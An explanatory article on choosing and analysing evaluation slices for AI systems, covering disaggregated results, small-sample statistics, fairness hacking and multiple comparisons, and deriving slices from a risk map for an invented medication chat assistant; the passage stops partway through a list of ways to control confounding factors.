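# Choosing and Analysing Slices in AI Evaluation: Risk-Based Subgroups, Small Samples and Multiple Comparisons

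## What is an evaluation slice, and what does an average score hide?

To evaluate an AI system, evaluators collect test cases with known right answers, run the system on them and summarise the results in one number, such as accuracy (the share of cases it gets right) or the error rate (the share it gets wrong).

An average score can hide a system's complete failure on one group. *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Guo and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a test set with 100 cases, 90 from group A and 10 from group B. The system gets every case from group A right and every case from group B wrong, so its overall accuracy is 90%.

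Overall accuracy is the average of each group's accuracy, weighted by the group's share of the cases. Here that gives 0.9 × 100% + 0.1 × 0% = 90%. If a group supplies 10% of the cases, getting all of them wrong instead of all of them right lowers the average by only 10 points. For a group that supplies 1%, the drop is a single point, which most readers would never notice. The average also depends on the mix of cases. If the same system were used in an office where half the users belonged to group B, its overall accuracy there would be 50%.

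A slice is a subset of evaluation cases that share a stated property, such as a language, a lighting condition or an age group. Slices are also commonly called subgroups, subpopulations or strata, according to Stanford AI Lab's *Discovering systematic errors with cross-modal embeddings*. A disaggregated evaluation reports performance separately for each slice instead of only on average. Barocas and colleagues use the term "disaggregated evaluation" for groups of people, but it has since been used more broadly. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (Kawano, Li and Parker, 2026) also applies it to types of benchmark task and types of conversation.

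### Slices of people and slices of conditions

Slices of people are the better-known kind. A Harvard-led team that tested four AI models for diagnosing cancer from tissue slides found gaps by race, gender or age in about 29% of the diagnostic tasks, according to SciTechDaily's *What AI Learned From Cancer Slides Shocked Researchers*. Slices of conditions group cases by the circumstances in which the system has to work. Researchers have broken down face-recognition results by pose and lighting since the early 2000s.

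A slice defined by a circumstance, such as whether a patient has been treated, can matter as much as one defined by a demographic trait. Stanford AI Lab describes models that detect collapsed lungs in chest X-rays partly by the presence of a chest drain, a tube that doctors insert as treatment. These models often miss the collapse in patients who have no drain yet, for whom a missed diagnosis could be fatal.

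For chatbots, one such condition is the length of the conversation. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) tested 15 language models on the same kinds of task, given either in one complete message or spread over several. Performance was 39% lower on average across six tasks when the task was spread over several messages. The models tended to guess at missing details early, attempt a full answer too soon and then rely on that answer.

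Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model Claude Fable 5.1 gives a more recent example. On single messages about suicide and self-harm that posed a potential risk, 99.3% of the model's replies were harmless. Without a system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer gives a model), the model behaved appropriately throughout in 60% (±14 points) of simulated multi-turn conversations. With the system prompt from Anthropic's consumer app, the figure was 94%. The single-message test scores one reply and the multi-turn test scores a whole conversation, so the gap between 99.3% and 60% does not cleanly measure the effect of conversation length, but the multi-turn result could not have been predicted from the single-message score.

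An average over many slices can hide a poor result on one of them. In the same document, Anthropic reports 94.0% average accuracy on a knowledge test in 42 languages, from French to Yoruba, but gives no figure for any single language. If each language counts equally, 41 languages at 95% and one at 53% would also average 94%. There is no particular reason to think this happened, but a reader can't rule it out from the average alone.

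A condition can also affect some groups of people more than others. Barocas and colleagues point out that poor lighting harms face detection more for people with darker skin than for people with lighter skin. An evaluation run only in good light would miss this difference.

### Gender Shades and the intersections of groups

The best-known disaggregated evaluation is *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018). It tested commercial products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that guess a person's gender from a photograph, and sliced the results by gender, skin type, and the combination of the two.

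IBM's classifier had an overall error rate of 12.1%. The rate was 20.3% for women and 22.4% for people with darker skin, but 34.7% for women with darker skin, against 0.3% for men with lighter skin. Slicing by one property at a time hid much of the problem, because the rate for women combined darker-skinned women with lighter-skinned women, whose error rate was 7.1%. The other two products also did worst on darker-skinned women, with error rates of 20.8% and 34.5%.

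Existing datasets could not have supported this comparison. Buolamwini and Gebru examined two. Darker-skinned women made up 4.4% of the people (22 women) in IJB-A, a US government benchmark of 500 public figures, and 7.4% in Adience, a benchmark for gender and age classifiers. (Barocas and colleagues print the two percentages the other way round, but the skin-type totals in the original paper fit only this order.) Buolamwini and Gebru therefore built their own dataset from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of it, or about 270 people.

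The choice of dataset also changes the overall error rate. Weighting IBM's error rates for the four combinations of gender and skin type by the make-up of IJB-A gives an overall rate of about 5% instead of 12.1%, even though the classifier and its error rate for each group stay the same.

The study had consequences outside research. IBM no longer makes facial recognition or analysis software, and Microsoft announced it would retire gender classification from faces, according to the Algorithmic Justice League's *Celebrating 5 Years of Gender Shades*.

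### Confirmatory and exploratory evaluations

Barocas and colleagues distinguish confirmatory from exploratory evaluations. In a confirmatory evaluation, the evaluators want conclusive evidence about a difference in performance between slices, so they have to state clear hypotheses and design the test, like a scientific experiment, to keep the risk of a wrong conclusion low. In an exploratory evaluation, they look for differences without claiming to settle anything, which gives them much more freedom in the design. What they find can then become the hypothesis of a confirmatory evaluation.

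Barocas and colleagues judge most well-known disaggregated evaluations to be exploratory, because confirmatory ones are so hard to carry out. In a confirmatory evaluation, the evaluators must account for every other factor that can affect performance. For example, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) found that face-recognition systems failed to match two photographs of the same person more often for Asian people than for Black or white people. NIST noted in its report that the photographs might be the cause, since the time between the two pictures differed from group to group. Similarly, if everyone with glasses in a test set also sits in poor light, evaluators cannot tell with confidence from that set whether the glasses or the light makes the system perform worse.

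The other obstacle is getting suitable data. A confirmatory evaluation needs enough cases in every group of interest, a sensible range of the other factors, and labels for all of them. Old datasets, pictures gathered from the web and records from a system in use usually fail to meet at least one of these requirements. Collecting new data directly from people is the most suitable option, but also the most expensive.

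*Gender Shades* was an exploratory study that left the cause of its main result open. Luck in the choice of portraits could hardly produce a gap of 34 points between about 270 women and about 385 men. The official portraits also kept lighting and pose fairly constant, and Buolamwini and Gebru found the same pattern when they looked separately at the South African portraits, where image quality was comparable across skin types. But they had no labels for age, facial expression, hairstyle or glasses. They suggested that darker skin might go together with facial shapes or styles of dress and grooming that were rare in the training data.

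A well-measured comparison can still be misinterpreted. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) shows that equal performance across groups is an unreliable sign of fairness when the data reflect real-world disparities. If people were selected into the dataset in a biased way, the comparison may be invalid unless the evaluators state explicitly how that bias arose.

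### Chance in a table of failures

Luck also affects results more in smaller slices. In this invented example, a company tests a speech-to-text system for a telephone helpline on 1,000 recorded calls and finds serious errors in 50 of them, an overall failure rate of 5%. The last column gives ranges calculated with Wilson's method, one of several formulas for this purpose.

| Slice | Calls | Failures | Failure rate | 95% confidence interval |
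|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet room | 800 | 32 | 4% | 2.8% to 5.6% |
| Street noise | 160 | 16 | 10% | 6.2% to 15.6% |
| Speakerphone | 20 | 2 | 10% | 2.8% to 30.1% |
| Moving car | 20 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 16.1% |

The company wants to know how often the system fails on all calls of a given kind, but it has only a sample. Another 20 speakerphone calls might have contained no failures, or five. The difference between the failure rate in the sample and the true rate is the sampling error, which tends to be larger when the sample is small.

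A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range. If we drew many samples and calculated a 95% interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. Street noise and speakerphone have the same observed failure rate, but the speakerphone interval runs from below the quiet-room rate to three times the street-noise rate. The moving car slice had no failures, but its true failure rate could well be 10% too, because a slice that fails 10% of the time will show no failures in 20 calls about 12% of the time.

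A p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one if two slices really had the same failure rate. Fisher's exact test, a standard method, gives a p-value of about 0.004 (4 in 1,000) for street noise against the quiet room and about 0.2 (1 in 5) for speakerphone against the quiet room. By convention, many researchers treat a p-value below 0.05 as evidence of a real difference and call it statistically significant. A large p-value does not show that two slices have the same failure rate. With 20 calls, the company may simply have too little data to detect a difference.

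An evaluator who decides from such a table can find a difference that does not exist, which is a false positive, or miss one that does, which is a false negative. These terms also describe mistakes by an AI system, as when a face-recognition system matches two strangers, but here they refer to mistakes by the evaluation. Power is the probability that an evaluation detects a difference of a given size when it exists.

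Power depends heavily on the number of cases. Suppose the company flags a slice when the quiet-room failure rate of 4% would produce at least that many failures less than 5% of the time. With 20 calls, the threshold is three failures. A slice that truly fails 10% of the time reaches that threshold in only 32% of samples, so the company would miss the weakness about two times in three. With 160 calls, the threshold is 12 failures and the power is 89%.

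### Two opposite errors

Evaluators who work with slices can miss a real weakness. They can also report a strength or weakness that is due only to chance or selection, as when the helpline company picks out the moving-car row after seeing the results and advertises a system that never fails on the road.

Missed weaknesses are probably common in medical AI, if only because so few studies look for them. Researchers at Osaka Metropolitan University reviewed 545 validation studies of commercial radiology AI products, according to *Bias bij medische AI blijft vaak buiten beeld* in the Dutch trade publication ICT&health. Only 77 of them, about 14%, gave both the size of at least one demographic group and the product's performance on it. Among the datasets for tuberculosis detection, 67% may have had too few patients for a reliable analysis by sex.

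Even a large study can produce chance findings when the slice is small. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) uses more than 250,000 critical-care admissions to find patient groups on whom two prediction models disagree. One small group, defined by both age and a cardiac diagnosis, showed high disagreement, but the estimate was too uncertain to justify treating the group as a priority. Only the broad cardiac group had enough patients for a statistically distinguishable result. In *Subgroup Validity in Machine Learning for Echocardiogram Data* (2025), models that read heart ultrasound did slightly better on female patients, but the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers labelled their subgroup results exploratory, mainly because the samples were small.

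With a fixed number of cases, guarding against one error makes the other more likely. If the helpline company flagged a slice at two failures in 20 calls instead of three, its chance of catching a slice with a true failure rate of 10% would rise from 32% to 61%, but its chance of falsely flagging a slice no worse than the quiet room would rise from 4% to 19%.

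## How can the choice of subgroups make a system look better than it is?

A flattering subgroup is a slice, or a way of grouping cases, that someone chooses after seeing the results because it makes the system look good. The helpline company used one when it advertised a system that never fails on the road. It could do this without falsifying anything because it had several slices to choose from.

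### The best of twenty slices

Suppose an evaluator tests a system on 20 slices of 50 cases each, and the true failure rate is 10% in every slice. The observed rates will still differ. Their standard error, the typical distance between an observed rate and the true one, is

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.1 × 0.9/50) ≈ 0.042, or 4.2 percentage points.

If the observed rates follow a bell curve, the lowest of 20 will be on average about 1.87 standard errors below the true rate, and the highest will be equally far above it. That puts the best slice near 2% and the worst near 18%. An exact calculation, which allows only whole numbers of failures, gives about 3% and 18.5%. In about half of all such evaluations, at least one slice will have one failure or none.

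If the evaluator reports only the five best slices, their combined failure rate will be about 5%, half the true rate of 10%. A confidence interval does not correct this error. For 13 failures in 250 cases, Wilson's method gives a range of 3.1% to 8.7%, which excludes the true rate, because the formula is valid only if the cases were not selected by their results. Larger slices reduce the error. With 500 cases in each of 20 slices, the best single slice would have a failure rate of about 7.5%.

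Selection has a similar effect when people choose between models. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) reports a test on 2,047 datasets in which picking the best of 10 model configurations by test score raised the average AUC by 0.040 compared with picking one at random. (AUC measures how well a model ranks cases, from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for a perfect ranking.) Luck explains only part of that gain, since some configurations are better than others. Similarly, a system's best slice may score well partly by luck and partly because its cases are easier.

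### Dropping, merging and redrawing groups

An evaluator can make a system look better than it is by leaving out slices where it performs badly, or by not looking where such slices are likely to be. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) found larger performance gaps between subgroups discovered by searching the data than between the usual slices taken from patient and image records.

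Researchers often drop small groups or merge them with others before the analysis begins. *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research* (Simson, Fabris and Kern, 2024) examined how researchers use a well-known dataset on COMPAS, a tool that scores how likely US defendants are to reoffend. The dataset has six racial categories. Of the 59 publications that explained how they handled race, 38 discarded some groups, 20 merged groups, and one kept the data as they were. Only that one treated Asian and Native American defendants as separate groups. Simson and colleagues suspect that researchers do this mainly because many methods and comparisons are simpler with two groups. If a system failed every Native American defendant, 58 of these 59 analyses could not have shown it. Merging hides failures too, as the combined error rate for all women did in *Gender Shades*.

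For a property like age, someone has to choose the cutoffs between groups. Suppose the helpline company's 1,000 calls include 60 from people aged 60 to 74, with 3 serious errors, and 40 from people aged 75 or over, with 8. The failure rate for "older callers" is 20% if the group starts at 75, but 11% if it starts at 60. *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* (2019) points out that results for race depend heavily on the categories and on how researchers measure them.

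Simson and colleagues also tested how much such choices matter. Nine publications had used the same bank's telemarketing data in seven ways, including three ways of dividing customers into two age groups. The team trained 13 models under each of the seven set-ups and ranked them. The rankings by predictive performance were similar, with an average correlation of 0.75, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The rankings by fairness were almost unrelated, with an average correlation of 0.04. Some of this disagreement is legitimate, because a few publications compared people by job or marital status instead of age, and a model can be fair in one respect and unfair in another.

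### Convenient test sets

Evaluators can also make a system look better by choosing which datasets to test it on. *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting* (Roque, Soares and colleagues, 2024) compared 13 forecasting methods on 13 datasets. By choosing which four datasets to report, a typical number for studies in this field, a researcher could present 46% of the methods as the best and 77% as one of the top three. Using six datasets instead of three cut the risk of naming the wrong winner by about 40%.

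*The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018), which describes a public collection of test datasets, demonstrates the problem with a worthless method invented for the purpose. The method beats the baseline on all 20 datasets in the comparison because the paper deliberately includes only datasets where it wins. The paper notes that an outsider has practically no way to know whether researchers chose a subset before or after they saw the results.

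### Switching the metric

The choice of metric can decide whether a system looks fair. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had given Black people medium or high risk scores more often than white people. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups. *Fairness Hacking* (Meding and Hagendorff, 2023) explains that both statements could be true because the two groups had different overall rates of reoffending.

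This invented example has 100 people in each group. In both groups, 60% of people with a high score reoffend and 10% of people with a low score do.

| Group | Reoffend | High score | High score and reoffend | High score among those who do not reoffend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 60 | 36 | 24 of 60 (40%) |
| B | 20 | 20 | 12 | 8 of 80 (10%) |

The tool treats the groups equally by Northpointe's measure, but by ProPublica's it wrongly labels people in group A four times as often. Someone who wanted a particular answer could choose the metric that gives it, though Meding and Hagendorff do not accuse either side of manipulation. The evaluator can also change the threshold above which a score counts as high. *When Fairness Metrics Disagree* (2026) proposes an index of how much fairness metrics disagree about the same model, and examines how the conclusions change with the threshold.

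### Fairness hacking

Meding and Hagendorff use the term "fairness hacking" for adding, removing or selecting attributes or metrics to make an unfair algorithm look fair. They modelled the term on p-hacking, which means trying different combinations of data and methods until a result becomes statistically significant. The analyst can keep one metric and vary the attributes, such as age, sex or race ("intra-metric" fairness hacking), or keep the attribute and vary the metric ("inter-metric" fairness hacking).

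One simulation gave each of 100 people 1,000 random yes-or-no attributes. A hypothetical algorithm was right 75% of the time, whatever a person's attributes, so any gap between groups was due to chance. The algorithm still looked clearly biased on some attributes, which a critic could pick, and fair on others, which its maker could pick. With about 50 people in each group, the standard error of the difference in error rates is about 8.7 points, so about 50 of the 1,000 attributes should show a gap of more than 17 points.

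For the metrics, they simulated a single random attribute. With equal accuracy in both groups, none of the differences was significant. They then made the algorithm's accuracy 70 points lower in one group. Several metrics now showed a significant bias, but three did not:

- Statistical parity compares how often each group gets a positive decision, whether or not the decision is right.
- The base rate is the share of people whose true outcome is positive, so it does not depend on the algorithm at all.
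- Average odds takes the average of two gaps, one in true positives and one in false positives. If the algorithm makes more mistakes of both kinds in one group, the gaps can cancel out.

Meding and Hagendorff then trained a model on a US medical survey to predict how much people use health care, and compared its results across 134 yes-or-no attributes. As in the simulation, the size and direction of the gap varied between attributes. For race, 4 of 12 metrics pointed to a bias against white people and 8 to one against Black people. For widowhood, 2 of 12 pointed to a bias against widowed people and the other 10 to one against everyone else.

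Evaluators can use defences against p-hacking, such as choosing the attributes in advance, to guard against hacking that varies the attributes. Hacking that varies the metric is harder to guard against, because two metrics can be equally valid statistically and still lead to opposite conclusions. Evaluators have to argue from the use of the system why one metric matters more. Meding and Hagendorff consider countermeasures to this kind of hacking to be at an early stage.

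### When the analyst wants no difference

In ordinary p-hacking, the researcher wants a significant result because journals prefer to publish those, but a company testing its own product for discrimination may want a non-significant one. Some of the usual protections against false positives then help the company.

One of these is the correction for multiple tests, which widens each confidence interval to make chance findings rarer. In the medical survey, Meding and Hagendorff calculated the gap by race on three metrics, first with uncorrected confidence intervals and then with intervals corrected for all 134 attributes. One of the metrics, equal opportunity, compares how often the model recognises people of each race who do use a lot of health care.

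| Metric | Gap by race, in points | Ordinary 95% interval | Corrected interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity | 12.1 | 0.3 to 23.8 | −9.3 to 33.4 |
| Error rate | 6.4 | 2.7 to 10.1 | −0.4 to 13.1 |
| Statistical parity | 8.4 | 5.0 to 11.8 | 2.2 to 14.6 |

All three gaps are significant before the correction, because their intervals exclude zero, but only the gap in statistical parity is still significant after it. (According to the paper's text, the gap in error rate is the one that stays significant, but the printed intervals contradict this.) A company that wanted to hide a racial gap could therefore test a hundred irrelevant attributes alongside race and correct for all of them.

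Such a company can also use small slices to make its system look better. The helpline system failed significantly more often in street noise than in a quiet room. Suppose the company divides its 160 street-noise calls into eight types, each with 2 failures in 20 calls. Each type has the same result as the speakerphone slice, which was too small to show a significant difference from the quiet room. The company can truthfully report that it found no significant difference for any type of street noise, although the system still fails on 10% of these calls. The wide confidence interval for each type would show that this is only weak evidence that street noise makes no difference.

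Medical researchers have made this mistake without intending to deceive anyone. In 1978, a trial of 585 people who had recently had a transient ischaemic attack (a brief interruption of blood flow to the brain) suggested that aspirin did not prevent strokes in women. Only 179 participants were women, too few to support that conclusion. The US Food and Drug Administration still approved aspirin for this use in men only, and did not include women until 1998, according to *A Critical Examination of Subgroup Analyses*.

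### One model, 28 evaluations

In *One Model Many Scores*, Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2024) tested how far such choices can move the score of a single model. Their models used US census data to predict which low-income people under 65 had public health insurance.

They measured fairness between racial groups with the equalized odds difference. For each group, this metric uses the share of insured people the model correctly labels as insured and the share of uninsured people it wrongly labels as insured. The score is the largest gap between any two groups on either share. It ranges from 0, where both shares are the same in every group, to 1.

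The researchers varied three decisions about the evaluation:

| Decision | Options |
|---|---|
| How to compare racial groups | White people against everyone else; or every group separately, using the largest gap |
| What to do with certain small groups | Keep them in the test data; or exclude them |
| Whom to test on | Everyone; the largest region; the region with the largest share of the privileged group; Los Angeles; San Francisco; only people without a military background; only US citizens |

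This gives 2 × 2 × 7 = 28 ways to evaluate the same model without changing any of its predictions. One model, chosen because its scores varied by a typical amount, scored 0.638 when the researchers used the full test data and compared every group separately, but a perfect 0 in another of the 28 evaluations. A second model, chosen for its high variation, went from 1 to 0. The researchers repeated this for 61,440 models, and for 94.51% of them the highest and lowest scores were at least 0.9 apart.

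Very small groups probably explain much of this spread. In a group with two insured people, the model can correctly label only 0%, 50% or 100% of them, and the largest gap between groups often comes from the group with the fewest people. The smallest racial group made up about 0.01% of the training data. A score of exactly 0 is also suspicious, because two measured rates rarely match unless the test set is tiny or the model gives almost everyone the same answer. Some of the options would be hard to defend, such as leaving out non-citizens when the system will be used on them. The experiment shows how far someone could push the score on purpose, and evaluators who each made sensible choices would probably disagree by less.

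### Multiverse analysis as a countermeasure

The same experiment also demonstrates a defence, multiverse analysis, which Simson and colleagues adapted from psychology. The evaluator lists the decisions that could reasonably be made in more than one way, runs the evaluation for every combination of choices (each called a universe) and publishes all the results. If a company advertises a fairness score of 0, a reader who can see the other 27 scores will know how much it depends on those choices.

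Varying only the evaluation takes little computing, because the model's predictions stay the same. Varying the model's design takes far more, since each version needs its own training run. Simson and colleagues found that a random 1% of their 61,440 designs was enough to identify the most influential design decisions.

The method depends on an honest list of decisions. A company could leave out the decisions that hurt its score, or add many that make no difference so that the results look stable. The share of universes with a good score also isn't the probability that the system is fair, because some universes are much more sensible than others. A multiverse analysis also makes it easy to find and report only the most flattering evaluation. Simson and colleagues warn against this use, and suggest that people with a stake in a system should be able to ask for the full set of results.

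Even a complete multiverse analysis does not show which evaluation is right for a given use. Evaluators can name the main evaluation in a written plan before anyone sees the results, then use the other evaluations to show how much the conclusion depends on that choice.

### Selection without intent

Evaluators can produce flattering results without trying to. Gelman and Loken (2013) argue in *The garden of forking paths* that even a single analysis can have a multiple-comparisons problem if the researcher would have analysed different data differently.

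Gelman and Loken write a test result as T(y; φ), where y is the data and φ stands for all the choices in the analysis, such as which cases to exclude and which groups to compare. If the researcher fixes φ in advance, the p-value is valid. A researcher who "fishes" runs the test with many versions of φ and reports the best result. They think a third situation, T(y; φ(y)), is more common, in which the researcher runs only one test but chooses it after looking at the data. The p-value is then not valid, because it describes what would happen across repeated samples, and in other samples this researcher would have run other tests.

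One of their examples is a study that linked men's upper-body strength to their views on redistributing wealth. Among the US participants, the result was not significant with the original set of questions, but it became significant after the researchers removed two questions that seemed unreliable in the US. Removing them may have been sensible, but the decision depended on the data.

Checking for faulty test questions only in the slices where a system does badly can make it look better than it is. Suppose a chatbot does badly on 15 test questions in Welsh. The evaluator checks them, finds three bad translations and removes them. Each removal is justified, but nobody checks the languages in which the chatbot did well, so any mistakes that raise its score stay in the data.

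Black, Gillis and Hall (2024), in *D-Hacking*, show how a developer could choose the wrong model by accident. They trained four types of model on Boston mortgage data, using a method meant to reduce the difference in approval rates between men and women, and repeated this with ten random splits of the data into training and test sets. Logistic regression was the least fair type on average, with a difference of 20.1%, while the others averaged between 9.0% and 10.6%. On one split, however, its difference was only 6.7%, the lowest of the four. A developer who used only that split would have picked the type of model that was least fair on average.

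### Aspirin and star signs

The classic warning about subgroups comes from ISIS-2, a trial of aspirin in more than 17,000 people with suspected heart attacks. Aspirin clearly worked. Within a month, 9.4% of the patients who took it had died of vascular causes, compared with 11.8% of those who did not. *Current misconception 3* (Peto, 2011) describes how the researchers then divided the patients by star sign, looked at all 12 results and combined the signs for which aspirin seemed least promising.

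| Star sign | Deaths with aspirin | Deaths without aspirin |
|---|---|---|
| Libra or Gemini | 150 | 147 |
| All other signs | 654 | 869 |

Aspirin appeared useless for people born under Libra or Gemini but seemed to halve the death rate among Capricorns. Each sign had about 1,400 patients, far more than most slices in an AI evaluation. Peto warns that many subgroup findings in medicine are statistically no more reliable than these, although doctors often believe them and change their treatments.

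Peto's advice for the star signs is to trust the overall result and give the subgroups little weight. That makes sense because nobody has a good reason to think aspirin works differently for people born in June. It would have been bad advice for *Gender Shades*, where the overall error rate was misleading. How much weight a slice deserves therefore depends partly on whether there was a good reason to expect a difference before anyone saw the results.

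## How are slices derived from the context of use and its risks?

A good reason to expect a difference usually comes from knowing how people will use a system and what could go wrong. Evaluators can record this in a risk map, a written account of where the system is used, whom it affects, how it can fail and how bad each failure would be. A planned slice is one that evaluators define and give a reason for before anyone sees the results it will be used to judge. If they derive the slice from the risk map, anyone can trace it back to a stated risk.

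Take an invented example. A public health service wants to offer a chat assistant that answers questions about medicines. Its evaluators can derive their slices in nine steps:

1. Describe the intended use and the misuse they can foresee.
2. List the people affected.
3. List the conditions in which the assistant has to work.
4. List the ways it can fail.
5. Judge how severe each failure would be and how many people are exposed to it.
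6. Name the factor that probably causes the failure.
7. Find an attribute of the test cases that they can observe and that stands for this factor.
8. Choose the levels or cut-offs of the attribute.
9. Give the slice a priority.

### What NIST asks for

The best-known official guidance of this kind is NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), which is voluntary and covers AI systems in any sector. Its *AI RMF Core* (2023), which sets out what organisations should do, has four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. In the map function, an organisation documents the system's purpose, its expected users, the settings in which it will run and the harm it could do, including harm from unintended uses. The organisation also estimates how likely and how large each impact is. It may then decide not to go ahead with the system.

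Under MEASURE, the organisation chooses metrics for the risks it listed under MAP, "starting with the most significant AI risks". It also has to document any risk it will not or cannot measure. NIST's *Measure*, a companion page of suggested actions, advises organisations to justify each omission and define acceptable limits for performance. It recommends disaggregated evaluation by factors including race, age, gender, ethnicity, ability and region. This list is incomplete for a medication assistant because it leaves out conditions of use, such as the length of a conversation.

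NIST is now revising the framework. In July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan instructed NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change. The 2023 text recommends demographically diverse teams and documented evaluations of fairness and bias, so the revision could weaken some of the official support for demographic slices. The basic process of mapping risks and then choosing measurements does not depend on those passages.

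NIST's draft *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (August 2026) goes further into how to build a test. It describes a four-stage method for test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV). The organisation builds its own assessment out of "Events" and "Tools", which produce data on "Blocks" related to the concepts it wants to measure. For the medication assistant, an Event might be a set of simulated conversations, and a Block might cover safe dosing. NIST took comments on the draft until 6 October 2026.

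Marks (2026), a risk consultant, writes in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist* that NIST's draft contains no standard list of tests that every system must pass. An organisation states its objectives, defines the measurements, applies them and then questions the results. Marks also highlights the draft's discussion of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure can stop being a good one once people treat it as a target. The same can happen to slices. If every medication assistant had to pass the same eight published slices, developers would tune their systems to those eight. The draft's answer to Goodhart's law is to combine several kinds of evaluation and to test in real use as well as on benchmarks.

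### Intended use, people and conditions

The health service intends its assistant for people with questions about a medicine they already take or have at home, such as what to do about a missed dose or whether they can take it with another medicine. The assistant is not meant to diagnose illnesses or change prescriptions, but some people will use it in unintended ways. Someone who has swallowed too many tablets may ask the assistant instead of calling for help, and someone else may ask how much of a relative's painkiller to take. The service can't prevent these questions by declaring them out of scope, so they belong on the risk map.

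The people affected include some who don't use the system themselves. In *Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems*, Madaio, Egede and colleagues (2022) count anyone whom another person's use of the system could directly affect. When a parent asks about fever medicine, the child takes the dose. Carers will ask on behalf of older relatives who take ten medicines a day. Pharmacists will get more calls if the assistant refers too many people to them.

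Many questions will come at night, when pharmacies are closed. People will type them on their phones, with spelling mistakes, or dictate them. Some will write in a language other than English, and some will mention an important fact only after the assistant's first answer.

The assistant's set-up is also a condition of use. In Anthropic's multi-turn test on suicide and self-harm, the same model did far better with the consumer app's system prompt than without one. The health service should therefore test its assistant with the exact prompt it will use after launch.

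### Failures, severity and exposure

The assistant can give a wrong dose, miss a dangerous combination of medicines, answer about the wrong medicine or fail to recognise an emergency. It can also be too cautious and send people with harmless questions to a hospital, where they wait for no reason, and some may stop taking a medicine they need. An assistant that refused every question would get a perfect score in an evaluation that counted only dangerous answers.

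To compare these failures, the service could estimate the number of serious harms a month:

serious harms = questions × failure rate × share of failures that cause serious harm.

Suppose it expects 200,000 questions a month, including the three kinds below, and assumes a failure rate of 1% for each.

| Kind of question | Questions a month | Failures | Share causing serious harm (a guess) | Serious harms a month |
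|---|---|---|---|---|
| How to store a medicine | 40,000 | 400 | 0.01% | 0.04 |
| A child's dose | 6,000 | 60 | 2% | 1.2 |
| A possible overdose | 400 | 4 | 25% | 1.0 |

Questions about storage produce the most failures but almost no serious harm. The order of the other two depends on a guess about how often a wrong children's dose causes serious harm. If the rate were 1% instead of 2%, the estimate would fall to 0.6 a month and overdoses would come first. With guesses this rough, it's safer to sort the failures into a few broad bands of severity and use exposure only to order the risks within a band.

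Total error counts can also hide a high error rate in a small group. Suppose the assistant answers 180,000 questions a month in English and gets 1% wrong, and answers 1,000 in Somali and gets 10% wrong. English speakers receive 1,800 wrong answers and Somali speakers receive 100, but a question asked in Somali is ten times as likely to be answered wrongly. The service needs to consider the risk per question as well as the total.

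Car-safety engineers also consider controllability, the chance that someone can still prevent the harm after the system has failed. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) uses it in the safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use) for SMIRK, an experimental system that brakes a car when it is about to hit a pedestrian. SMIRK can miss a pedestrian or brake for something that is not a pedestrian, which the developers call ghost braking. They rate a missed pedestrian as very severe, but the driver can still brake. Ghost braking is slightly less severe, though it can also be fatal, and the driver cannot counteract it. The developers decided that each hazard needed its own requirements.

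The same reasoning applies to medicines. If the assistant gives a wrong dose for a prescription that someone has yet to collect, the pharmacist may notice, but a parent measuring out syrup in the middle of the night is unlikely to have anyone to correct the error.

### From a cause to an attribute

To define a slice from a risk, the evaluators need some idea of when the failure is more likely. The risk alone is not enough, because the assistant could miss a dangerous combination of medicines in any conversation.

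*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* found that the models it tested tended to answer too early and then stick to that answer. This suggests a slice of conversations in which the user gives important information after the first answer. For example, a user of a medication assistant might ask whether ibuprofen is suitable for back pain, hear that it is, and mention two messages later that they take warfarin, a blood thinner. Taking the two together raises the risk of serious bleeding, and an assistant that sticks to its first answer would miss that risk.

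Instead of conversation length, the evaluators would do better to record which message first mentions the second medicine, because this is closer to the suspected cause. A long conversation about ten unrelated questions may carry no extra risk, while a conversation of only three messages can contain this problem. The earlier study justifies the slice, but it used other tasks, so the evaluators still have to measure the failure rate themselves.

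The suspected cause of differences in performance between languages is that the model has learned from less medical text in some languages than in others. Evaluators usually can't inspect the training data, but they can observe the language of a message. The service also needs a separate result for every language it offers, because a developer's average over many languages doesn't show how the assistant performs in Somali, for example.

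Dictated questions are a risk if the speech recogniser mistakes the name of one medicine for another. A Stanford study of five commercial speech-recognition systems, discussed by Barocas and colleagues, shows how evaluators can narrow down the cause of such errors. All five systems made more word errors for Black speakers than for white speakers. Both groups said the same sequence of words, so the systems' language models, which predict likely word sequences, would have treated them alike. The researchers could therefore be fairly sure that the acoustic models, which process the sound, were responsible. The health service can similarly test each dictated question in typed form as well. If the assistant fails only on the dictated version, the recogniser is probably at fault.

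### Keeping other factors under control

Slices often differ in more than the attribute that defines them. If Somali speakers happen to ask more about children's doses, a higher failure rate in Somali might be due to the subject and not the language. Barocas and colleagues describe three ways to handle such additional factors, each with a cost:

- **Use data that reflect real use.** The service could collect questions that people actually ask in each language. The failure rates would then be realistic, but the evaluators could not separate the effect of the language from that of the subject.
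- **Hold the other factors constant.** Translators could put the same 300 questions into every language. A difference in results could then not come from harder questions. But translators write tidy sentences, while real users may mix two languages or use a brand name from another country, and the test would miss failures that occur only then.
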